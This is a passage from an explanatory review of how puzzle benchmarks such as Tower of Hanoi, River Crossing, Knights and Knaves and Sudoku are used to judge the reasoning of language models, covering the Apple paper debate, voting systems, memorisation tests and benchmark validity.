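River Crossing has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three people. Lawsen pointed out that the first version of the Apple paper included such puzzles anyway. The simulator counted every response to them as a failure, so a model that correctly recognised a puzzle as impossible would have scored zero.

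The revision leaves these puzzles out. Shojaee and colleagues explain that puzzles with six or more pairs need a boat that holds four, which changes their structure, but they don't say plainly that the original items were impossible. They argue that their main finding still holds because most models failed with three pairs and a boat that holds two. In that puzzle, the first mistake typically came at the fourth of the 11 crossings. In an example with two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet incorrectly identified a rule violation in its own solution.

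An 11-move puzzle is too short for the token limit or tedium to explain the failures, so they are the paper's best evidence that the models reasoned badly. This evidence may not apply to other models from the same year, though. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions and found that it had little trouble when the boat held two. With a boat that size, the puzzle can be solved for up to three pairs. Unless the researchers tried only two pairs, Gemini could solve the three-pair puzzle that Apple's revision relies on.

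Gemini also solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but this version has a simple repeating solution. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the pattern repeats. Actors always stay with their agents, so the rule about other agents never restricts a move. Each round trip gets one more pair across, so 98 round trips and a final crossing are enough, for a total of 197 crossings. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

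### Does a longer solution mean a harder puzzle?

Shojaee and colleagues use "compositional depth" to mean the number of moves a puzzle requires. Lawsen objects that this measure confuses the work of writing out a solution with the difficulty of finding it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the smallest disk moves every second turn, always in the same direction around the pegs. On the other turns, only one legal move leaves the smallest disk in place. A solver who knows this never has to search. In River Crossing, by contrast, each trip offers a choice of passengers, and a bad choice may not cause trouble until several trips later.

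Lawsen quotes a Blocks World prompt that requires the *minimum* sequence of moves, which can be much harder to find than any solution. The simulator would have accepted a longer solution, but the models were not given that information. The prompt printed in the revised paper requires only a sequence.

Shojaee and colleagues agree that the number of moves doesn't predict which puzzle will be harder for a model. The models they tested solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with about 100 moves, yet failed at other puzzles with about ten. They don't think the choices at each move explain this, because River Crossing with three pairs has far fewer possible sequences than the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. But the number of possible sequences hardly matters when a simple rule determines every move, as it does in the Tower of Hanoi.

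"The Illusion of Thinking" suggests that the models may have seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training. This explanation is less convincing for the three-pair version, a classic puzzle usually told about jealous husbands and their wives. The models may have failed because the paper used an unfamiliar story about actors and agents. Testing them on both versions could show whether the story made a difference.

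### What happened when the models got the algorithm

In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put a solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The models still failed at about the same sizes. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, told Gary Marcus that a model is not working in a "logical and intelligent" way if it does no better when it only has to follow given steps. Marcus quotes the exchange in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*

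The two algorithms require very different things of the solver. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm is recursive. To move ten disks, the solver moves nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and moves the nine on top of it. It moves the nine disks by the same method, and so on down to one disk. A model that follows this algorithm has to remember which of up to ten nested tasks it is carrying out.

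The algorithm for Checker Jumping tries each possible move in turn and backtracks when it gets stuck, so the model still has to search for the solution rather than follow a list of steps. The lack of improvement on this puzzle is therefore weak evidence about whether models can follow instructions.

Perhaps the algorithm didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi because the models already knew one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave their models the strategy that language models most often suggest when not given one. If a model already knows a method but makes mistakes carrying it out, repeating the method won't help much. Raju and Netrapalli still saw accuracy fall when the prompt included a more direct method, and attributed the fall to accumulated errors.

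### Reasoning and reliability

Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks the Apple results confirm an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks do well on problems similar to those in their training data and tend to fail on others. Failing at the Tower of Hanoi is embarrassing because an AI program solved it in 1957 and beginning students write programs that solve it today. Users who see a model succeed with four disks can also wrongly conclude that it has a general solution.

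Marcus also considers the objection to the paper that many people make mistakes with eight disks too. He answers that people invented computers to do long, tedious jobs reliably. He wants artificial general intelligence to combine human adaptability with the reliability of a machine, so he doesn't accept human weaknesses as an excuse. He also argues that language models don't have the excuse of a poor memory.

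Chan argues that there is a middle ground between reasoning in a fully general way and repeating what has been memorised. People, for example, catch a ball using rules of thumb, without solving the equations of its flight. A learner may start by memorising examples, then develop simple rules of thumb, and later find rules that work much more widely. For Chan, the important question is how well a model's strategies carry over to real tasks, which can't be judged from a few toy puzzles.

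The disagreement is partly about which ability matters. Marcus is right about reliability, because someone who needs 255 correct moves can't use a model that usually makes a mistake by move 50. But unreliable execution doesn't show that a model can't solve unfamiliar problems. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus calls language models great on familiar problems and suspect on anything else. That view is hard to reconcile with the AI-generated proofs of late 2026, such as the proof that VP ≠ VNP, which models could not have copied from training data.

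### Should a model be free to use code?

Lawsen asked several models for a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise score. Printing the 32,767 moves directly would take more than 300,000 tokens.

Chan sees the ability to write such a program as a sign that a model understands the puzzle. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can already run code, so Chan asks why anyone should judge a model without its tools. It would also make sense for a person faced with a thousand moves to write a program. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025), cares only whether models are useful once people understand their limitations.

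Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study the models' reasoning, not get the answers. They compare a model with a student who complains about doing integration by hand when software could do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. They also doubt that a model could coordinate several tools reliably if it can't carry out a sequence of steps. Marcus adds that models sometimes write incorrect code.

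The two sides are talking about different tests. A score without tools shows how long a model can carry out a procedure by itself, while a score with tools shows what a user could get from it. Asking for a program, as Lawsen did, isn't a good test of reasoning either, because models have probably seen many programs for the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues also make this point, and accept that tools would be more informative for puzzles with no known program. Adding a new rule, such as a ban on moving disks directly between two of the pegs, would make the coding test better, unless that version is already a textbook exercise.

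A model can use tools well without being good at long manual procedures, because writing a ten-line program takes far fewer steps than listing a thousand moves. In Bie and colleagues' addition test, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better with code than without it.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues, from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, in a system they call MAKER. It works as follows:

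1. A program gives the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. It collects more replies to the same prompt until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. It accepts that answer and uses the new position in the next prompt.

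Suppose the model gets a single move right with probability *p*, there is only one plausible wrong answer, and errors are independent. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right move wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle:

| Lead needed | Each reply right 99% of the time | Each reply right 99.9% of the time |
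|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a small increase in the lead can make up for a much larger number of moves. Voting works much less well if each reply contains many moves, because two replies seldom agree on all of them. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed then grows exponentially with the number of moves per reply.

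The system finished without an error. But not all errors were independent, and a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding long replies and badly formatted ones reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

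The error rate for a single move hardly changed as Meyerson and colleagues added disks. A position in a large puzzle is apparently no harder than one in a small puzzle for a model that has the strategy and needs to make only one move. This counts against Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' idea that larger versions are inherently harder, and it fits the view that single models fail because they have to get so many moves right in a row.

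But the whole system solved the puzzle. The model was given a strategy and a task already divided into steps, while an ordinary program kept track of the position and counted the votes. Each response needed only one move and no plan. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this by separating insight (finding a way to solve a problem) from execution. They tested only execution, and they leave open whether models really think. A single model's failure at ten disks therefore still measures what that model can do alone.

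### When voting picks the wrong move

MAKER's method depends on the right answer being the most common one. If a model gets a step right only 40% of the time and nearly always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a three-vote lead lowers its chance of choosing correctly to 23%, and requiring a larger lead lowers it further.

*LEAD*, a March 2026 paper from EPFL and Apple, found this problem in Checker Jumping. It tested GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, with a full strategy in the prompt and 50 runs at each size. The table shows the share of puzzles solved without a single mistake:

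| Checkers of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest solution (moves) | 195 | 224 | 255 | 288 | 323 |
| One reply per move (%) | 0 | 36 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| One move at a time, with voting (%) | 20 | 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| LEAD method (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

With voting, the system solved every puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour, none with 15, and nearly all with 16. This pattern is hard to explain by the puzzle's overall difficulty. A few steps, which differed between models, caused most of the failures. The models usually chose the right move but miscopied the board. On its hardest steps, GPT-5.2 tended to write an extra B in a long row of blue checkers, while o4-mini tended to leave out an R.

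Shojaee and colleagues had also seen models do worse at one puzzle size than at a larger one, or make their first mistake earlier in a longer puzzle. They took this as a sign of inconsistent reasoning. In Checker Jumping, at least, some of the pattern may come from models losing count of identical letters, and *LEAD* suggests that giving each checker its own number might help. This explanation doesn't apply to the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk already has a number and o4-mini's errors came mainly from choosing the wrong move.

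The LEAD method first prompts the model for a single move several times. If the replies differ, it has the model write the next eight moves from both the current position and an earlier one, then settles the disputed move by vote. GPT-5.2 got one difficult move right half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier. So a little context can prevent mistakes, even though a long history tends to cause them.

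With this method, GPT-5.2 used an average of 43.5 million tokens to solve a puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, or about 135,000 per move. In another set-up, which used fewer tokens, the model wrote as many moves as it could and then started afresh from the position it had reached. On the larger puzzles, this worked better for GPT-5.2 than asking for one move at a time without voting.

These results come from a low effort setting, so they don't show the best GPT-5.2 could do in a single response. GPT-6.1 Sol's near-perfect score on Mohsenvand's 1,000-digit sums is a better guide to how much single models have improved. Such a sum has about as many steps as the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, where the models of early 2025 usually made a mistake within the first hundred, although adding a column is a different task from moving a disk.

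## Can a model score well by memory or a shortcut?

A model can't recall the answer to a newly generated puzzle, but it can still use a method it learned on thousands of similar puzzles. To test how well such a method works on different puzzles, researchers change a familiar puzzle and see whether the model's score falls. Models from 2024 and 2025 often did much worse on changed puzzles, though in many cases the change also made the puzzle harder.

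### What a new item rules out

Much of this research uses Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. *Exploring the Limitations of LLMs Logical Reasoning Capabilities Using Knights and Knaves* (Scholz, 2025) gives an example in which one person says the other is a knave, and the other says they are both the same type. If the first person is a knave, the second must be a knight. But then the second person's claim that they are the same type is false, and a knight can't make a false claim. So the first person is a knight and the second is a knave.

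The method is to assume a type for one person, follow the consequences, and reverse the assumption if they lead to a contradiction. It works on every puzzle of this kind, including new ones.

Generated Knights and Knaves puzzles only partly separate reasoning from memorisation, although *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes them as a way to "clearly separate true reasoning ability from memorization". Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, estimate that their generator can make about 10²⁴ different puzzles with eight people, but the two-person puzzles, like 4×4 Sudokus, are few enough to memorise. Even when a puzzle is certainly new, solving it doesn't show whether the model's method would still work if the rules changed.

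Four kinds of change test this more directly:

- New names or objects leave the logic as it was. If accuracy falls, the model probably relied on familiar wording.
- A new rule makes the usual method give wrong answers, so the model has to adapt it.
- A larger puzzle tests whether the method works beyond the sizes the model has practised, although errors also add up over a longer solution.
- An unsolvable puzzle catches a model that always produces an answer.

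### Famous puzzles in disguise

The Einstein puzzle, a logic grid puzzle about five houses, appears with its solution on many websites. In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) reworded it and the similar Zebra puzzle without changing their logic. They translated each clue into symbols, so that "the dog owner drinks coffee" became A = B, and then filled in new words. In some versions they replaced one to five whole categories, for example swapping drinks for hobbies. In others they kept the categories but changed the items, for example from yellow to azure.

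The score was the share of cells that a model filled in correctly, and random placement would average 20%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle, but their scores fell almost to 20% when all five categories were new, and also when only the items were new. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model tested, stayed accurate with up to two new categories and then declined. With new items in the old categories, it still scored clearly above chance.

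The disguised clues have the same logical form as the originals, so the puzzle needs the same deductions. The result is therefore good evidence that the GPT models had mostly recalled the solution. Qwen2.5-72B's scores also suggest recall. The model came close to the GPT models on the original Einstein puzzle, but on newly generated puzzles with four houses and five categories it got 26% of the cells right, where guessing gives 25%. However, some of those puzzles had harder types of clue.

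The results for the Zebra puzzle were less clear. Most models did better when Beyer and Reed rephrased the clues in uniform sentences than when they used the wording found online, the opposite of what we would expect if the models were recalling the text. Beyer and Reed also tested only three disguised versions for each kind of change.

### Memorising and learning at the same time

Xie and colleagues measured memorisation by making a small change to a puzzle that a model had solved. They replaced one person's statement, or part of it, so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Their memorisation score is

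accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and 45 of those again after the change, its score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

An unreliable model can get a fairly high score without memorising anything. If it has a 60% chance of solving any puzzle, old or new, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Comparing a model's results on puzzles it has trained on with its results on puzzles it hasn't is therefore more informative than the score alone.

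The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on puzzles of each size. GPT-4o mini got almost all its training puzzles right. On eight-person training puzzles the memorisation score was around 0.5, and scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on unseen ones. Both results suggest the models had memorised many of the puzzles.

In another version, knights always lied and knaves told the truth, and accuracy dropped almost to zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models ignored the new definition because they associate knights with honesty. A model that does this will fail even if it reasons well from the usual definition, so failing this test is weak evidence that it memorised particular puzzles.

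The same training also made the models better at puzzles they had never seen. Practice on one size usually helped with the others. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with answers but no reasoning steps, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none, and about 90% of those with four or five people. Llama 3 8B, though not GPT-4o mini, improved even when every training answer had at least one person's type wrong. It could not have done so by repeating those answers. A model that has memorised some puzzles may therefore also have learned to solve others.

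### HardcoreLogic

Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *HardcoreLogic*, applied changes to ten kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and the Tower of Hanoi. They compared 1,389 ordinary puzzles, mostly from *Enigmata* and *ZebraLogic*, with 5,250 changed ones. The changes were of three kinds:

- Some puzzles were more complex, with larger grids, more blanks or vaguer clues.
- Some had an unfamiliar form, such as Sudoku regions with irregular shapes, or a new rule, such as a ban on repeated digits along the diagonals.
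- Some had no solution.

All 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored lower on the changed puzzles. Because some puzzles combined several changes, Liang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each change cost the open models:

| Estimated change in accuracy (percentage points) | Larger search space | Unfamiliar form | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | −39 | −23 | −14 |
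| Minesweeper | −25 | 0 | −30 |
| Binario (filling a grid with 0s and 1s) | −74 | – | – |
| Tower of Hanoi | – | −23 | – |

Scores fell most when the search space was larger, but this is a poor test of memory because a larger search space makes a puzzle harder for any solver. The token limit may also have contributed to the drops, since open models had 32,768 tokens for reasoning and any run that didn't finish within that limit counted as wrong.

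The "unfamiliar form" column for Sudoku combines two changes, new symbols and a new layout, that had very different effects. Replacing digits with letters made little difference. Irregular regions caused most of the drop, lowering scores by about 52 points in puzzles with no other change.

Liang and colleagues' error analysis gives only limited support to their conclusion that the models rely heavily on memorised stereotypes. They examined 50 wrong answers to changed puzzles from gpt-oss-120b, the best of the open models. In 18% of them, the model had misunderstood the puzzle or used an unsuitable method. Invented facts (38%) and hopelessly long searches (28%) were more common. However, misunderstandings and unsuitable methods were more frequent than on the ordinary puzzles, as we would expect if the model relied on memorised stereotypes.

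The unsolvable Sudokus contain a blank cell whose row, column and region already use up all nine digits. The prompt told models how to report that a puzzle had no solution, so a model could get credit for noticing the problem. But a model can also give this response because it failed to find an answer. When Liang and colleagues read a sample of correct reports, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B had usually justified them, while MiniMax-M1 more often had not. Evaluators who score models on unsolvable puzzles therefore need to check the reasoning, or at least count how often the model wrongly rejects solvable puzzles.

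### Does a changed rule just make the puzzle harder?

Changing a rule in Sudoku often makes the puzzle harder. Liang and colleagues chose Sudokus that have several solutions under the ordinary rules and only one under the extra rule. This guarantees that the extra rule matters, but it also requires more blank cells. A solving program had to make more decisions on these puzzles too, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the 14-point drop.

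Minesweeper provides a better control. Normally, each number shows how many of the surrounding cells contain mines. In the changed version, it shows how many separate groups those mines form, so three mines that touch one another count as one. The changed puzzles came with more numbers and required fewer decisions from the solving program than the ordinary ones, yet model accuracy fell by about 30 points. Replacing the digits with letters lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the puzzle's strange appearance can't explain the drop either.

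The control rules out a longer search as the cause, but each deduction may still be harder. The solver must work out which mines would touch before it can use a number, and a count of decisions doesn't measure that work. The disguised Einstein puzzle is a stricter control because every deduction stays the same. However, it can only test whether a model depends on wording, not whether it can adapt to a rule. Giving a model equal practice on both versions of Minesweeper could help separate the effects of harder deductions and unfamiliarity. If the model then did equally well on both, the original gap probably came from unfamiliarity.

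### A small network that learned Sudoku

Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters, in 2025 along with the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. One part of the network updates its internal state quickly and another slowly. These updates repeat until the network stops and outputs a full grid, without writing out any reasoning.

HRM solved 55% of the test puzzles, while the language models in the same study solved none. The paper attributes this to training on only 1,000 puzzles, but *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), which uses the same data, gives each puzzle 1,000 altered copies. Swapping digits or rearranging blocks of rows turns one Sudoku into another with the same logic. The nearly perfect Sudoku results that Wang and colleagues also report come from training on 3.8 million puzzles. HRM was trained on puzzles from the same collection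 as the test, so its lead over the language models doesn't show that it reasons better in general.

In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* examined which parts of HRM's design mattered on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Replacing the fast and slow parts with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered accuracy by only about 5 points. Repeatedly refining the answer and training on the example grids of the test tasks both mattered much more. Going from one round of refinement to eight doubled the score. A network trained only on the test tasks' example grids still scored 31%, compared with 41% when it also had examples from 560 other tasks. These experiments didn't include Sudoku, where the parts may matter to different degrees.

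Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM could fail on a Sudoku grid with a single blank cell. On very easy puzzles, it often found the solution and then changed it to a wrong one. It had been trained only on hard puzzles, and adding partly completed copies of them to the training data fixed the problem. On hard puzzles, HRM's answer typically stayed wrong for many rounds and then became right almost at once. Ren and Liu call this guessing. They raised HRM's accuracy to 96.9% by giving it more and better attempts.

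Ordinary Sudoku programs also guess and backtrack, so guessing isn't necessarily a sign of poor reasoning. HRM's failure with one blank is stronger evidence, because anyone who understands that a row needs nine different digits can fill in the last one. HRM must therefore have learned something narrower than the rules.

### CRAM and the 99.996% score

Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, solved 99.996% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles with a far simpler system, CRAM, after 42 milliseconds of training on one graphics processor. It updates a design from the 1980s that gives every completed grid a number called its energy. For a full grid, this is

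*E* = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) + Σ *B*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ).

The first sum runs over all pairs of cells, and *K*ᵢⱼ is the cost of having digit *a*ᵢ in cell *i* and digit *a*ⱼ in cell *j*. The second adds a cost for each digit on its own. Each of the 3,240 pairs of cells has 81 combinations of digits, which makes about 262,000 pair costs, all starting at zero.

During training, CRAM adjusts its energy function so that each digit in a solved grid is the most likely one given the other 80. To solve a new puzzle, it fills the blanks at random and changes one cell at a time, mostly in ways that lower the energy. It stops when the energy is as low as that of the solved training grids. It sometimes ran out of steps, but it never returned a wrong grid.

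After training, CRAM penalized equal digits in exactly the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, and every other penalty was zero. Hoover and colleagues then built a version without training by assigning the same positive penalty to equal digits in each of those pairs. Its energy is the number of clashes multiplied by that penalty, and it solved every test puzzle.

CRAM scores high on Sudoku-Extreme but isn't a general reasoner. Its designers specified the number of cells, the nine possible values and the use of costs between pairs of cells, a form that fits Sudoku perfectly. CRAM can't read a rule in English, and a different puzzle needs a new set of costs. Hoover and colleagues conclude that a high score on such benchmarks only shows that a model has learned a few rules about pairs of cells.

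A language model with the same score may still have learned more, because it isn't designed around an 81-cell grid and has to work out the task from the prompt. The score is better evidence of flexible reasoning when the system wasn't designed for Sudoku and had little practice at it.

*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) tested another specialised network on 200 Sudokus with the extra diagonal rule. The network solved none when it had only the standard rules, and all 200 after the researchers added prohibitions learned from grids whose only rule concerned the diagonals. It could combine the two sets of rules, but it needed example grids to learn a rule that a language model can get from one sentence.

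### Scores after training on the same kind of puzzle

Researchers now use Knights and Knaves puzzles to train models as well as to test them. *A Simple "Motivation" Can Enhance Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses the puzzles for reinforcement learning, and *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) rewards intermediate steps with the help of a logic solver. If a model has been trained on these puzzles, a good score on new ones still reflects a real skill, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar problem.

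Training can also invalidate tests for memorisation. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) explains that the Knights and Knaves generator in *Reasoning Gym* already varies people's names and the terms for the two types, such as heroes and villains. A model trained on this generator has seen many such changes, so its accuracy after another change of names shows that the training worked. To test adaptation, an evaluator needs a rule that the generator never produces.

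Even a clear difference between models is hard to interpret without knowing what they were trained on. In Scholz's tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy halved between the simplest and the most complex Knights and Knaves puzzles, while the accuracy of o1-mini and o4-mini fell only slightly. The two OpenAI models may reason better, or OpenAI may have trained them on more puzzles of this kind. The 10,000 examples that helped GPT-4o mini so much are few by the standards of commercial training.

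An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by inventing a puzzle family after the models' release, or by giving every model the same practice before the test. Including items easier than those in training also helps. When Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on written solutions to eight-person puzzles, it sometimes got stuck on two-person ones, listing assumptions and contradictions without reaching a conclusion. HRM's failure to fill in a single blank is the same kind of mistake. A test with only hard puzzles would not have revealed either.

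## Do scores on these tasks predict reasoning elsewhere?

Models that score well on puzzles usually score well on other tests too, but that may be because larger and better-trained models do better at nearly everything. Training a model on puzzles can also improve its mathematics, though training it on science questions seems to help about as much. Researchers also disagree about what counts as reasoning, which affects how much a puzzle score can show about it.

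### From a puzzle score to a claim about reasoning

Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of Sudokus, and someone concludes that it is good at reasoning. The score alone can't support that conclusion. The argument also needs:

- a definition of reasoning that is clear enough to exclude something, such as recalling a published solution
- coverage, meaning that the puzzles represent the main kinds of problem the definition includes
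- agreement with other measures, so that Sudoku scores rank models in much the same order as other tests of reasoning do (convergent validity), and in a less similar order to tests of something else, such as factual knowledge (discriminant validity)
- reasons to reject rival explanations, such as memory, practice on the same kind of puzzle, or an answer format that suits some models better than others

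Coverage is a particular problem for Sudoku because each puzzle includes every rule and relevant fact and has exactly one solution. A doctor or a programmer often has to decide which facts matter, notice that one is missing, and choose between answers that are each partly right. Even a perfectly random sample of Sudokus doesn't test those skills.

A model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, also doesn't predict how well it will do on problems with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues point out that students take the AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

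### How often benchmarks supply the evidence

Bean and colleagues began their review with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and a team of 29 specialists kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks. Across all subjects, 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others for a similar ability, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only artificial ones.

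These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also stops in 2024, before *Enigmata*, *BeyondBench* and most of the other puzzle suites.

Generated puzzles make some of the review's recommendations easy to follow. A generator can sample items randomly, which only 17.1% of the benchmarks did, and can produce fresh ones. The review also recommends testing the skills that a task requires but isn't meant to measure. For example, if a Sudoku prompt gives the grid as a string of 81 characters, an evaluator could first ask the model to copy out a completed grid, because a model that can't do that will fail at the puzzle however well it reasons.

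### Correlations across benchmarks

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) compared the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were difficult for language models in 2022. The tasks include deduction puzzles and stories in which people swap objects. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, where 1 means both tasks rank the models in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

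Correlations between individual pairs of tasks varied widely around the average. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks that both involve looking up attributes in a list, but only 0.11 between a task about sport and Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth. None of the models wrote out their reasoning, because the score depended on which multiple-choice letter a model rated most probable. The correlations may be different for reasoning models that work through each problem.

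In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of them for their main analysis. The model rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed about as closely with those on knowledge benchmarks as with one another, which made the two kinds of test hard to tell apart.

They checked this on individual questions by predicting which ones each model would get right. One method used the same ability score for both benchmarks in a pair, and the other used a separate score for each. If two benchmarks measure different abilities, separate scores should predict better. For a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark, separate scores improved prediction by only 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For two reasoning benchmarks, the improvement was 0.016. It was much larger (0.062) when one benchmark tested whether models refuse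 harmful requests and the other whether they refuse harmless ones, so the method can detect a difference.

The way Desai and colleagues ran the tests may have made reasoning look more like knowledge. For questions with a single correct label, they used instructions such as "Respond only with a number" so that a program could mark the answers. A model without a reasoning mode therefore couldn't work through a problem in writing before answering.

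They also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models similarly. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. The clearest divide was between benchmarks scored by another language model and the rest. Both puzzles and mathematics problems usually require an exact answer that a program can check, so some of the agreement between them may come from the shared format rather than the reasoning they require.

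These studies offer little evidence about how models perform on long agent tasks. Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark that takes more than one turn, and all of the tasks Kearns used are multiple choice. A model that adds long numbers reliably might make fewer mistakes in a long programming task. But an agent can also run its code, read the error message and try again, and a puzzle without tools doesn't test how well it does that.

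### How model size creates a correlation

Two scores can be closely correlated even if they have no skill in common. Suppose four small models and four large ones take a Sudoku test and a coding test:

| | Sudoku and coding scores (%) |
|---|---|
| Small models | 10 and 10, 10 and 20, 20 and 10, 20 and 20 |
| Large models | 70 and 70, 70 and 80, 80 and 70, 80 and 80 |

Across all eight models, Sudoku and coding scores have a correlation of 0.97, because the large models are better at both. Among the small models alone, a model's Sudoku score doesn't predict its coding score, and the same is true among the large ones. Either score could therefore help someone choose between a small model and a large one, but the correlation wouldn't help them choose between two large models or tell them whether teaching a model Sudoku would improve its coding.

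Kearns tested whether model size explains the correlation between scores by predicting each score from the model's number of parameters and then correlating the residuals. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

The rest could come from a shared reasoning ability or from differences in training. Two models with 7 billion parameters may have learned from very different amounts and kinds of text, and the better-trained one will tend to do better on both tests. Size alone was a fairly poor predictor, explaining 12% to 52% of the variation in scores on a task.

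The same problem affects studies that look for a general factor, a single underlying ability that would explain why models' scores rise and fall together. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies mostly reflected model size, which those studies had left out. Once the analysis included size, the dominant factor disappeared and several narrower abilities fitted the scores better. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, so their results don't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. The two may simply improve together as developers build better models.

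Adding more models to a study may not help much if the models are alike. On *Puzzling-Bench*, which uses puzzles written by people, nine models tended to fail on the same items, so they provide much less information than nine unrelated models would. The best, GPT-6.1, solved 74.8% of 255 puzzles, and all nine together solved 91%. But when the researchers combined the models one at a time, always choosing the one that solved the most remaining puzzles, the second-best model added only one solved puzzle.

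### Puzzle training mixed with mathematics

Researchers can control for model size by training a single model to solve puzzles better and checking whether its other scores change. Several projects are based on the idea that they will. *SynLogic* (2025), a collection of 35 kinds of generated logic problem, starts from the hypothesis that logic is a building block of general reasoning.

*Enigmata* reports that Qwen2.5-32B, after training on the suite's puzzles, beat o1 and o3-mini on the *Enigmata* test and ARC-AGI. It scored 32.8% on ARC-AGI and 0.6% on the harder ARC-AGI 2. Adding the puzzles to the training of Seed1.5-Thinking, a much larger model, also improved its results on the AIME and on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions.

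It is hard to tell how much the puzzles contributed to this improvement, which the *Enigmata* project page calls a "free lunch". The 32-billion-parameter model was also trained on ARC-AGI puzzles and mathematics problems, so its ARC-AGI score doesn't test transfer to a new kind of puzzle, and its mathematical ability may owe more to the mathematics problems. The result for Seed1.5-Thinking is more interesting because the puzzles were added to the training of a model that was already strong. Showing that the puzzles were responsible would require comparing them with an equal amount of other extra training.

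Marking errors also affect some *Enigmata* scores. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) found that in two of the 36 puzzle families, the checker accepted only one stored solution even though others were valid. It removed a third family, crosswords, because the generator had filled gaps in the grids with made-up letters.

### PuzzleClone

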